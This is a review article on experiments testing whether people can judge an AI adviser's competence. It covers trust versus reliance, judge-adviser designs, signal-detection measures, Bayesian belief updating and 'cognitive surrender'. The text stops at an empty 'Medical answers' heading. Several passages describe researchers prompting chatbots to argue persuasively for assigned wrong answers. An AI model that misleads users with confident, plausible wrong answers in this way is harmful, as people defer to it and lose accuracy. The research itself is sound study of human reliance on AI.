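# Can people tell a competent AI adviser from an incompetent one? The experimental evidence

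## What it means to judge an AI adviser correctly

Researchers call an AI system an adviser if the person using it is free to accept or reject its answer. This includes a chatbot asked about medical symptoms, legal letters, investments or family quarrels, and a program that flags a skin lesion as suspicious but leaves the decision to a dermatologist. An adviser's competence is how often its answers are right on the task at hand, and its fairness is whether it treats people or sides alike when nothing relevant distinguishes them. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on whether ordinary users can judge either quality from how the adviser behaves and what it or its maker says about it.

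Researchers disagree about whether people can tell a competent AI adviser from an incompetent one. Some think users learn from experience which adviser is reliable. Others think users defer to the AI whether it is good or bad. A third group thinks a confident tone or a little agreement influences users more than a good record does.

Judging an AI adviser is hard because people usually ask for advice when they lack knowledge, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, such as a finished sudoku. But someone who asks whether a mole needs a biopsy can't easily check the answer, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

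### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

"Trusting" an AI can mean several things that don't always go together in practice. Actual trustworthiness is how much the adviser deserves to be relied on, and perceived trustworthiness is how much the user thinks it does. Trust is an attitude, which psychologists usually define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Reliance is what the user does with the advice.

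Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that any step in this chain can fail. People can overestimate or underestimate a system's reliability. They may also act on its advice despite reporting little trust in it. In one cross-cultural study cited in the paper, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Everett and colleagues also separate trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, because a highly capable system can still be deceptive. Competence and fairness therefore need separate tests.

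*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something a person does, whatever the person feels. For example, a programmer who complains about a chatbot's mistakes and then pastes in its insecure code has overrelied on it.

### How users form an opinion of an adviser

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) set out the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the most explicit account of how actual trustworthiness leads to perceived trustworthiness. They adapted it from psychological work on how people judge one another's characters. People cannot see extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and a lot of talking. Similarly, users have to infer an adviser's trustworthiness from cues such as the look of the interface, the speed of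 an answer, a published accuracy figure, a company logo or a colleague's opinion.

Four conditions have to hold for a user to infer an adviser's quality correctly from a cue. First, the cue must be relevant, meaning that it is related to that quality. An adviser's results on the task meet this condition. A popular brand meets it only weakly, and a human-like manner may not meet it at all, since a designer can give one to any system. Second, the cue must be available. The quality of the training data would be informative, but users can rarely inspect it. Third, the user must detect the cue, which is unlikely if it sits behind a link that is hard to notice or if time is short. Fourth, the user must utilise the cue properly, by interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give more weight to a small sample of their own experiences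 with a system than to the results of large-scale testing, and that an error at the start of an interaction damages a system's standing more than a later one.

Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university about ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot, a bought-in model with the university's logo and colours. The 116 people who regularly used both trusted the university's version more and reported fewer made-up answers from it. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the branding worked as a cue. But they did not vary the logo experimentally, and the two systems also differed in ways that could reasonably affect trust, such as how they handled chat data. The survey therefore fits the model but does not prove that the logo caused the difference.

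Under this model, an assessment can be justified and still inaccurate. If a usually reliable system does badly in some situation and the user could see no sign of this, a user who trusted it drew the proper conclusion from the evidence but was wrong. Better cues would help this user, but lessons in scepticism would not. Actual trustworthiness also depends partly on what the user needs. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time. A novice who would do worse alone may reasonably consider it trustworthy, while an expert may want 95%.

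They also point out that end users have to make two judgements. Like an auditor, they have to judge whether the system is good in general, but they also have to judge whether a particular answer is among the 5% that are wrong according to the documentation. Most of the trouble in interpreting the experiments comes from failing to separate these two judgements.

### The judge-adviser design

To observe reliance, experimenters mostly use a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant is the judge and the AI is the adviser. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and picked out the features the explanation had highlighted, as a check that they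 had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

Unless participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI followed it or already thought the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them collected an answer before giving the advice.

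When the answer is a number, experimenters can measure how far a participant moves toward the advice. Suppose a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, the adviser says 1870, and the participant settles on 1860. The participant has moved halfway, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants saw the correct answers as they went along. They gave an average weight of 0.52 to a good adviser and 0.26 to a poor one.

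Two-option questions show less about reliance, because a judge who already agrees with the adviser has no answer to move towards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats only disagreements as evidence of reliance, which leaves four outcomes. A judge who starts with the right answer and receives wrong advice either keeps that answer or switches, and switching is overreliance. A judge who starts with the wrong answer and receives right advice either accepts the correction or misses it. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* goes further and shows its machine-learning model's advice only when it contradicts the participant. This makes every piece of advice informative, but participants only ever see the adviser disagree with them, and few people encounter a chatbot that way.

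Ibrahim and colleagues more broadly doubt that this design suits conversational AI. The design needs a clear point at which a person receives advice and accepts or rejects it, and a long exchange with a chatbot may not have one. The chatbot may have influenced how the user framed the question several messages earlier, and its answer may be partly right. The design still works well enough for questions with one correct answer, which supply most of the evidence on competence.

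### How experimenters make an adviser incompetent

To test whether people notice incompetence, researchers have to create an incompetent adviser. They commonly use one of four methods, which test different things.

An experimenter can script the AI's errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions designed to make the AI's advice wrong, once with a live system and once with answers generated beforehand to rule out malfunctions. Scripting lets the experimenter control exactly how often the adviser errs and on which questions, but the experimenter also decides which cues accompany the errors. A real system's mistakes might cluster on hard questions or come with odd phrasing that an attentive user could learn to spot. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, and they warn that such studies may not reproduce how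 people behave with a real one.

Using a real but imperfect model avoids this problem, because its mistakes are natural. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets, including one with a model that predicted rearrest correctly in 67% of cases and one with a model that spotted deepfake videos 78% of the time. But if an experimenter compares a weak chatbot with a strong one, the two will usually differ in fluency and length as well as accuracy, so people may prefer the strong one for its prose.

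A third method instructs a capable model to defend wrong answers. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used hidden prompts to set whether a chatbot would be accurate on reasoning puzzles, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had a model argue for whichever answer they assigned. This method has the advantage of changing accuracy while keeping style roughly the same. But the resulting adviser is more like a skilled liar than an incompetent adviser, so people's failure to catch it is weak evidence of how they would do with honest mistakes. On two-option questions, an adviser that is right half the time is worthless, but one that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right once the user notices, because the user can pick the other option.

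Finally, an experimenter can just state the adviser's accuracy. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, whose data Berger and colleagues included in their reanalysis, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and in one condition they saw the model's verdicts together with its accuracy. In the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the experimenter gives participants a relevant cue and tests only whether they notice it and weigh it sensibly, not whether they would have discovered the adviser's quality for themselves.

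### A worked example

Suppose two advisers answer two-option questions. Adviser P is right 80% of the time and adviser Q 50%, which is chance level. A user follows 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, whichever adviser gives it. Following advice means giving a final answer that matches it.

The first measure is discrimination, or how well the user tells right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues calculate it as d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise. In this theory, each piece of advice leaves the user with an impression of how plausible it is, and the user follows advice that seems plausible enough to pass some threshold. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but the impressions vary, so those of right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves. D-prime is the distance between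 the centres of these curves, in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means that right and wrong advice look the same to the user.

The calculation needs only the two rates of following:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 1.28 for 90% and 0.52 for 70%, so d-prime, the difference between them, is about 0.76. Both d-prime and the threshold are the same for the two advisers, because the user treats their advice in the same way. The threshold is low, meaning that the user accepts most of the advice.

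The results per 100 questions are not the same.

| Per 100 questions | Adviser P | Adviser Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice given | 80 | 50 |
| Right advice followed | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong advice given | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 | 35 |
| All advice followed | 86 | 80 |
| Final answers right | 78 | 60 |

The user followed P more often than Q, and did much better with P, without ever judging the advisers. P gave more right answers, and right answers tend to look more plausible, which is enough to produce the six-point gap. The gap would appear even if the user didn't know there were two advisers, so it doesn't show that the user recognised the better one.

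A user with the same d-prime who had also worked out how good P and Q are would do best, on the same bell-curve assumptions, by lowering the threshold for P until nearly all its advice passes and raising it for Q. This user would follow P about 97% of the time and Q only 50% of the time, and would answer about 80% of questions correctly with P and 65% with Q. The 47-point gap in following, compared with six points for the first user, reflects this user's opinion of the advisers.

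Calibration is how closely people's reliance on an adviser matches its competence. In the example, following P 86% of the time, when P is right 80% of the time, looks like decent calibration, but following Q 80% of the time is far too much. An experiment that included only P would have missed the problem. An exact match is not ideal either, because someone who could not tell P's right answers from its wrong ones and followed a random 80% of them would be right 68% of the time, while copying every answer would give 80%. It is therefore more informative to ask whether reliance rises and falls with competence. Schlicker and colleagues note that researchers have used "calibrated trust" for at least three different things, one of which is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which is the same as discrimination.

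The amount of overreliance measured also depends on how it is defined. Suppose this user is right 60% of the time when working alone, and that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the advisers'. Of P's 20 wrong answers, the user would have made the same mistake unaided on 8. On the other 12, the user started with the right answer and switched to P's wrong one 6 times. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts all 14 final errors on P's wrong advice as overreliance, while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a stricter one that counts only the 6 switches. For Q the counts are 35 and 15. Both conventions are legitimate, but a figure from one cannot be compared with a figure from the other.

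Under the same assumption, a user can seem to discriminate while ignoring the adviser completely. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone and never changes an answer will match 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, for a d-prime of about 0.51. Berger and colleagues therefore calculate d-prime only from cases where the adviser contradicts the user. Across their ten datasets, people adopted contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d-prime of roughly 0.43, which is poor, and show a strong tendency to stick with one's first answer.

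That tendency greatly reduced participants' accuracy in the hotel-review data. The model was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time, so participants would have done well to copy the model every time. They mainly lacked an accurate opinion of the adviser, and scrutinizing each answer closely could not have made up for that.

Confusing the two judgements can also make an interface look better than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that drew on more than one kind of data. Participants relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of decisions with the bare advice and 66.9% with the richest display, which broke the advice down by type of data and added explanations. But participants with the richer displays were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed the AI more often, and this was enough to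 raise the share of appropriate decisions because participants across the whole experiment overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice (20.8% of trials against 9.7%).

To test whether people judge advisers, a study has to hold the advice constant while varying the adviser's reputation. Jones and colleagues do this with a last round in which every adviser, whatever its record over the four earlier rounds, contradicts the participant and is right for about half of participants. If people follow one adviser more than another in that round, the difference has to come from their opinion of the adviser.

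## The view that people learn which adviser is reliable

People do form opinions about how reliable human advisers are. In the experiment on historical dates described above, participants gave the good adviser about twice as much weight as the poor one. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one.

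People can undervalue advice in general and still know whose advice is better, so this view doesn't require them to use advice well. In a related experiment, Yaniv (2004, *Receiving Other People's Advice*) asked 30 students to date historical events and then showed them another student's estimate. Splitting the difference would have been a sensible default, since the estimates came from similar students, but participants moved only 27% of the way toward the other estimate on average.

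People can learn which adviser is reliable when they see the right answers, which isn't very surprising because they only have to keep a rough score. Learning this without seeing the answers would be much more impressive, and more useful to someone who asks a chatbot a question they can't check.

### Learning without the right answers

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this with a perceptual task. Two boxes of dots flashed on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and participants judged which box held more. The program adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 71% of the time. One of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. All four sounded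 sure on half of their answers, so participants couldn't pick out the better advisers by their confidence. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others saw only a summary of their own accuracy after each block.

In both groups, the 80% advisers shifted participants' answers more than the 60% advisers. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in each group, and with 23 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the tone. Participants in the group without the tone also tended to rate the better advisers higher, but the difference was not large enough to rule out chance.

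Jones and colleagues discuss three ways psychologists have suggested people might identify the better adviser without seeing the correct answers. One is by noticing absurd answers, which bad advisers sometimes give. Anyone who knows roughly when steamships appeared will doubt an adviser who dates the Suez Canal to 1710. Another is by checking advice against what they half know, since a good adviser's answers tend to fit it. A person who can't recall the date but associates the canal with the 1860s will find 1870 more plausible than 1830. Yaniv's participants behaved as if they made checks like these, giving less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimates. Unfortunately, this also means discounting good advice when one's own estimate is far off.

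The remaining route is agreement. On two-option questions, if the user's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, they give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong:

share of questions on which they agree = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Better advisers therefore agree more often, but the gap is narrow. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard 100 answers from each adviser. After that many, the worse adviser would, by chance, have agreed at least as often as the better one for roughly one user in eight.

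Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people get a clearer signal of an adviser's accuracy by giving more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer. Suppose the same user is right 90% of the time when sure and 55% of the time when unsure. When the user is sure, the better adviser agrees 74% of the time and the worse one 58%. When the user is unsure, they agree 53% and 51% of the time, so agreement barely helps to tell them apart. Taking confidence into account can also show people that an adviser is better than they are, which they can't learn by only counting agreements, because a user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser only 70% of the time. A simple model that weighted agreement by confidence predicted participants' final answers somewhat better than a model that only counted agreements.

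This depends on the user and the adviser making unrelated mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung removed this condition by controlling how often each adviser agreed with the participant as well as how often it was right. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. It agreed slightly more often when participants were wrong than when they were right, so an ideal participant would have become less confident when it agreed. Participants without the tone rated the advisers by how much they agreed. Accuracy made no difference to these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far participants moved their answers. For participants with the tone, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still increased their trust somewhat.

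A third experiment tested the role of confidence directly. The three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed mostly when the participant was already sure. Without the tone, participants trusted this adviser more than one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence. With the tone, they trusted it less than one that agreed mostly when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

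So judging an adviser by how often it agrees with the user works reasonably well if the adviser is independent, but badly if it shares the user's blind spots. It's not obvious which kind of adviser a chatbot is, since a model trained on what people have written has probably absorbed some of their misconceptions. When Jones and colleagues fixed how often AI assistants disagreed with participants, so that participants couldn't use agreement to judge them, reliance no longer tracked the assistants' accuracy unless participants saw the right answers.

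### How fast people change their minds about an AI

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured whether people learn as much as they should about an AI from its answers. In the study, 240 American adults used one simulated assistant for three tasks. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the right answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

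The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot is either adviser P from the worked example, which is right 80% of the time, or adviser Q, which is right 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The overall chance of a right answer is then 65%. If the chatbot answers correctly, the probability that it is P rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65, or about 0.62. A wrong answer would reduce it to about 0.29.

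Real users don't have just two candidates in mind, so Biswas and colleagues allowed the AI's accuracy to take any value. In the version of the rule they used, the user's starting opinion counts as a number of imaginary answers already seen, and each real answer moves the belief by a simple step:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the number of imaginary answers, and t is the number of real answers so far. If someone starts out thinking the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen four answers (n₀ = 4), their estimate should rise by 8 points to 68% when the first real answer is right and fall by 12 points to 48% when it is wrong. Part of the unevenness that Yaniv and Kleinberger found in reputations is therefore rational, because a mistake is more informative than a success when people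 expect an adviser to be right more often than not.

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires (the slope relating their actual changes to the correct ones was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). At that rate, the person in the example would go up by about 4 points after a right answer or down by about 6 after a wrong one. Over ten rounds, following the rule would take this person to 81% for an AI that got nine answers right and 39% for one that got three right. Moving half as far would take them to about 71% and 49%. They would underestimate the good AI and overestimate the bad one, but they would still rate the good one higher.

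The slope depends on how firmly each participant held their starting opinion. Biswas and colleagues worked this out by asking people beforehand what they would think if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. The slope therefore means that people reacted about half as much as their own predictions implied. Many of these predictions made no sense, and the strictest check left fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. Looser checks gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result doesn't depend on which trials were dropped.

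These beliefs also affected whether people handed questions to the AI. With self-confidence held constant, participants who put the AI's chance of being right 50 points higher had about 2.6 times the odds of handing it the question. Participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to do so.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict for a single system, since an assistant that keeps making grammar mistakes gives its user some reason to doubt its travel plans. But in this experiment the inference was misleading, and chatbot users often have occasion to make it because they use the same system to check spelling and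 ask about medical symptoms.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Users need to spot an adviser's wrong answers as well as judge it overall. An AI's stated confidence could help if users can learn to interpret it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds to learn. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots along with a confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only clue.

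The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores meant different things in each. With standard scores, it made sense to believe the AI when its confidence was above 50%. The sensible cut-off was 75% when the scores were too high and 25% when they were too low. In the last group the scores were reversed, so the AI was more often right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence scores | Judgements correct, rounds 1–10 | Judgements correct, rounds 41–50 |
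|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. The AI's overconfidence did no lasting damage as long as it was consistent and participants found out about its mistakes.

Li and Steyvers explain the pattern with a model in which each person has a baseline level of trust and a sensitivity to the AI's confidence scores. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected of the AI and what happened. By the model's estimate, people began by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, and that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. An inflated or deflated scale mainly requires a change in baseline trust, which people managed well. A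 reversed scale requires their sensitivity to change sign, and 44% of that group were still scoring 60% or less over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups. The people who failed had mostly stopped paying attention to the confidence score instead of learning to read it backwards.

This is good evidence that people can learn how informative a cue is. It is weaker evidence that they can pick the better of two advisers, since each participant saw only one AI and all the AIs were equally accurate. Real confidence scores are also rarely as informative as the cue used here, which would have let a perfect learner judge 97% of the answers correctly.

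### Experts choosing between conflicting answers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people working with real AI systems whose confidence was much less helpful. They ran two quiz tournaments for nine teams of experienced players, 23 people in all. Before playing, teams picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems they knew only by nickname. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One researcher watched the recordings and noted what each team based its choice on.

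Gor and colleagues looked at 307 cases in which a team revised its response, the AIs' agreement hadn't settled the matter, and at least one of the available answers was right. Teams that chose by their own knowledge of the subject, as they did in three quarters of these cases, ended up right 90.9% of the time. Teams that went by the AIs' confidence ended up right 54.5% of the time. (A slightly different count in the same paper gives 92.4% and 52.3%.)

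The contrast is weaker than it looks. Teams went by confidence in only 11 decisions (3.6%) and got 6 of them right, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. Teams also chose their own method, and presumably went by their knowledge when they had some, so the 90.9% doesn't mean that a team with two unfamiliar names would have done better by consulting its knowledge.

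Other parts of the tournament bear more directly on whether people learn which adviser is good. On questions where players raced to buzz in, an AI could answer on its own and lose points for its team, but the team could mute it. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and that these teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they made 73% of their muting decisions later than they should have, which fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured.

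Teams also came to pick better AIs. At the in-person tournament, the correlation between an AI's standing in the draft and the points it earned was 0.76. Online it was 0.57, which could be due to chance because there were only eight AIs. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right answer rose from 27% to 75% as play went on. Teams had some opportunity to discuss the AIs with other players, so they did not learn only from their own experience, but people outside laboratories also learn from others.

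### Users who know nothing about the subject

The quiz players could often recognise a right answer even when they hadn't come up with it. A person who knows nothing about a subject can't, and has few ways to learn which adviser is reliable without being told the right answers. Such a person doesn't know what range of answers is plausible, so absurd answers don't stand out, and has no partial knowledge to check a good answer against.

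Under the agreement formula, a user who is guessing on two-option questions (a = 0.5) agrees with every adviser half the time, however accurate the adviser is. A user whose misconceptions leave them right only 40% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 44% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 48%, so the worse adviser looks better. Agreement is more informative on open-ended questions, because two people who independently answer 1869 are unlikely to have chosen the same wrong date. But a beginner will seldom have an answer to compare.

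Not knowing a subject matters much less when people are shown the right answers. Li and Steyvers' participants could not judge any answer for themselves, and three of the four groups still ended up telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones more than 85% of the time. But they did the same task for 50 rounds and got immediate results. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to have a mole removed gets one answer and may never find out whether it was right.

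Even the quiz experts became much less selective when they were unsure. In about half of the cases they had no answer or weren't sure of it, and then they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Unsure teams that started out wrong failed to adopt a right answer from an AI only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% for confident teams. Relying on the AIs helped because they were better than the players on these questions. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, while the teams' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time. With worse AIs, the teams would have lost points by adopting answers this readily.

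## The view that people defer whatever the adviser's quality

When the quiz teams were unsure of an answer, they took an AI's answer almost every time. Some researchers think most people do the same, accepting what a fluent system tells them with little regard for how good its advice is.

### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system outside the head. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, using little intuition or deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a long division, and keeps reasoning about the rest.

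They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known one asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short rationale each time. The chatbot was therefore wrong about half the time for everyone who had it.

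In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which Shaw and Nave report as a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15.

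These scores understate the chatbot's effect on the people who used it, because they include puzzles on which participants never opened it. If participants did as well on those puzzles as people working alone, those who opened the chatbot were right about 92% of the time when it was right and 19% when it was wrong. On that estimate, when the chatbot was wrong, its users solved fewer than half of the puzzles they would have solved alone. The second experiment supports the assumption, since participants who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it.

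The two rates of following give a d-prime of about 0.62, slightly worse than the 0.76 of the user in the worked example. The same calculation for the other two experiments gives a wide range:

| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
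| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

The low figures are partly due to the choice of puzzles. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones many people would have given anyway. Someone who ignored the chatbot would have matched 46% of its right answers and up to 54% of its wrong ones, which gives a d-prime slightly below zero. Shaw and Nave couldn't exclude such matches because they didn't collect an answer before people opened the chatbot. People would probably be better at telling good advice from bad on questions where the wrong answer is less tempting.

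The researchers didn't measure scrutiny directly either. They counted a case as surrender whenever a participant opened the chatbot, got a wrong answer and submitted it, which happened in 73.2% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong. This count includes people who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found similar results with different displays. Participants who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, but the differences between displays could be due to chance.

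Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it did not fall reliably when participants received more wrong answers from it. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Even so, the answers they were more confident in were more often correct.

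### Time pressure, payment and personality

Shaw and Nave expected people to defer more when they were short of time. In their second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. People did worse with the limit. On the one puzzle that each person had to solve alone, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. But people under time pressure opened the chatbot no more often than the others, and the difference in how selectively they followed its answers could be due to chance. Regular chatbot users with the time limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

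Payment and feedback made a much bigger difference. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, which we wouldn't expect if they had learned only that it was unreliable. They had probably started to check its answers, which takes only a little arithmetic on these puzzles. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback did this, because participants got both or neither.

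Even these participants followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. They also did no better with the chatbot, solving 63.3% of puzzles when it was available and 64.2% when they had to work alone.

People also differed a lot in how readily they deferred. In the first experiment, where everyone had the same chatbot, participants whose general trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average participant's odds of following a wrong answer. Higher scores on a short intelligence test went with much lower odds of doing so. Participants who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, opened the chatbot less often and did better when it was wrong. But once they had opened it in this experiment, they were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers.

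Shaw and Nave's experiments concern whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave did not give one group a good chatbot and another a bad one, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about whether people recognise a bad adviser.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro looked at a different cost of deferring. They tested whether people still say they don't know something when an AI will always supply an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. People rarely write about such details online, so a model that has learned mostly from text tends to make them up. The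 model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrongly.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third experiment, average confidence was 30% without the AI and 76% with it. Over the three experiments that scored accuracy, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time alone and 9.2% with the AI.

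They then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. Under this rule, it pays to answer only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
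| AI, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

At these rates, a paid participant would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 4 cents without it. Payment still raised the share of right answers among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points in all three experiments that offered it, and paid participants asked the AI less often where asking was optional. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but they found no reliable sign of this. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to use it. That is plausible, though they did not record whether the people who rejected the AI's answer had looked the question up elsewhere.

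In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro described the participants as "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The fall in "I don't know" answers is weak evidence for this, since someone who has just read an answer has some reason to think they now know it. The fall in accuracy is better evidence. About two thirds of the right answers people would have given alone disappeared when they had the AI, so many participants must have dropped an answer they remembered, or could have guessed, for a wrong one. But the AI was almost always wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people defer less to a bad AI than to a good one.

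### Medical answers

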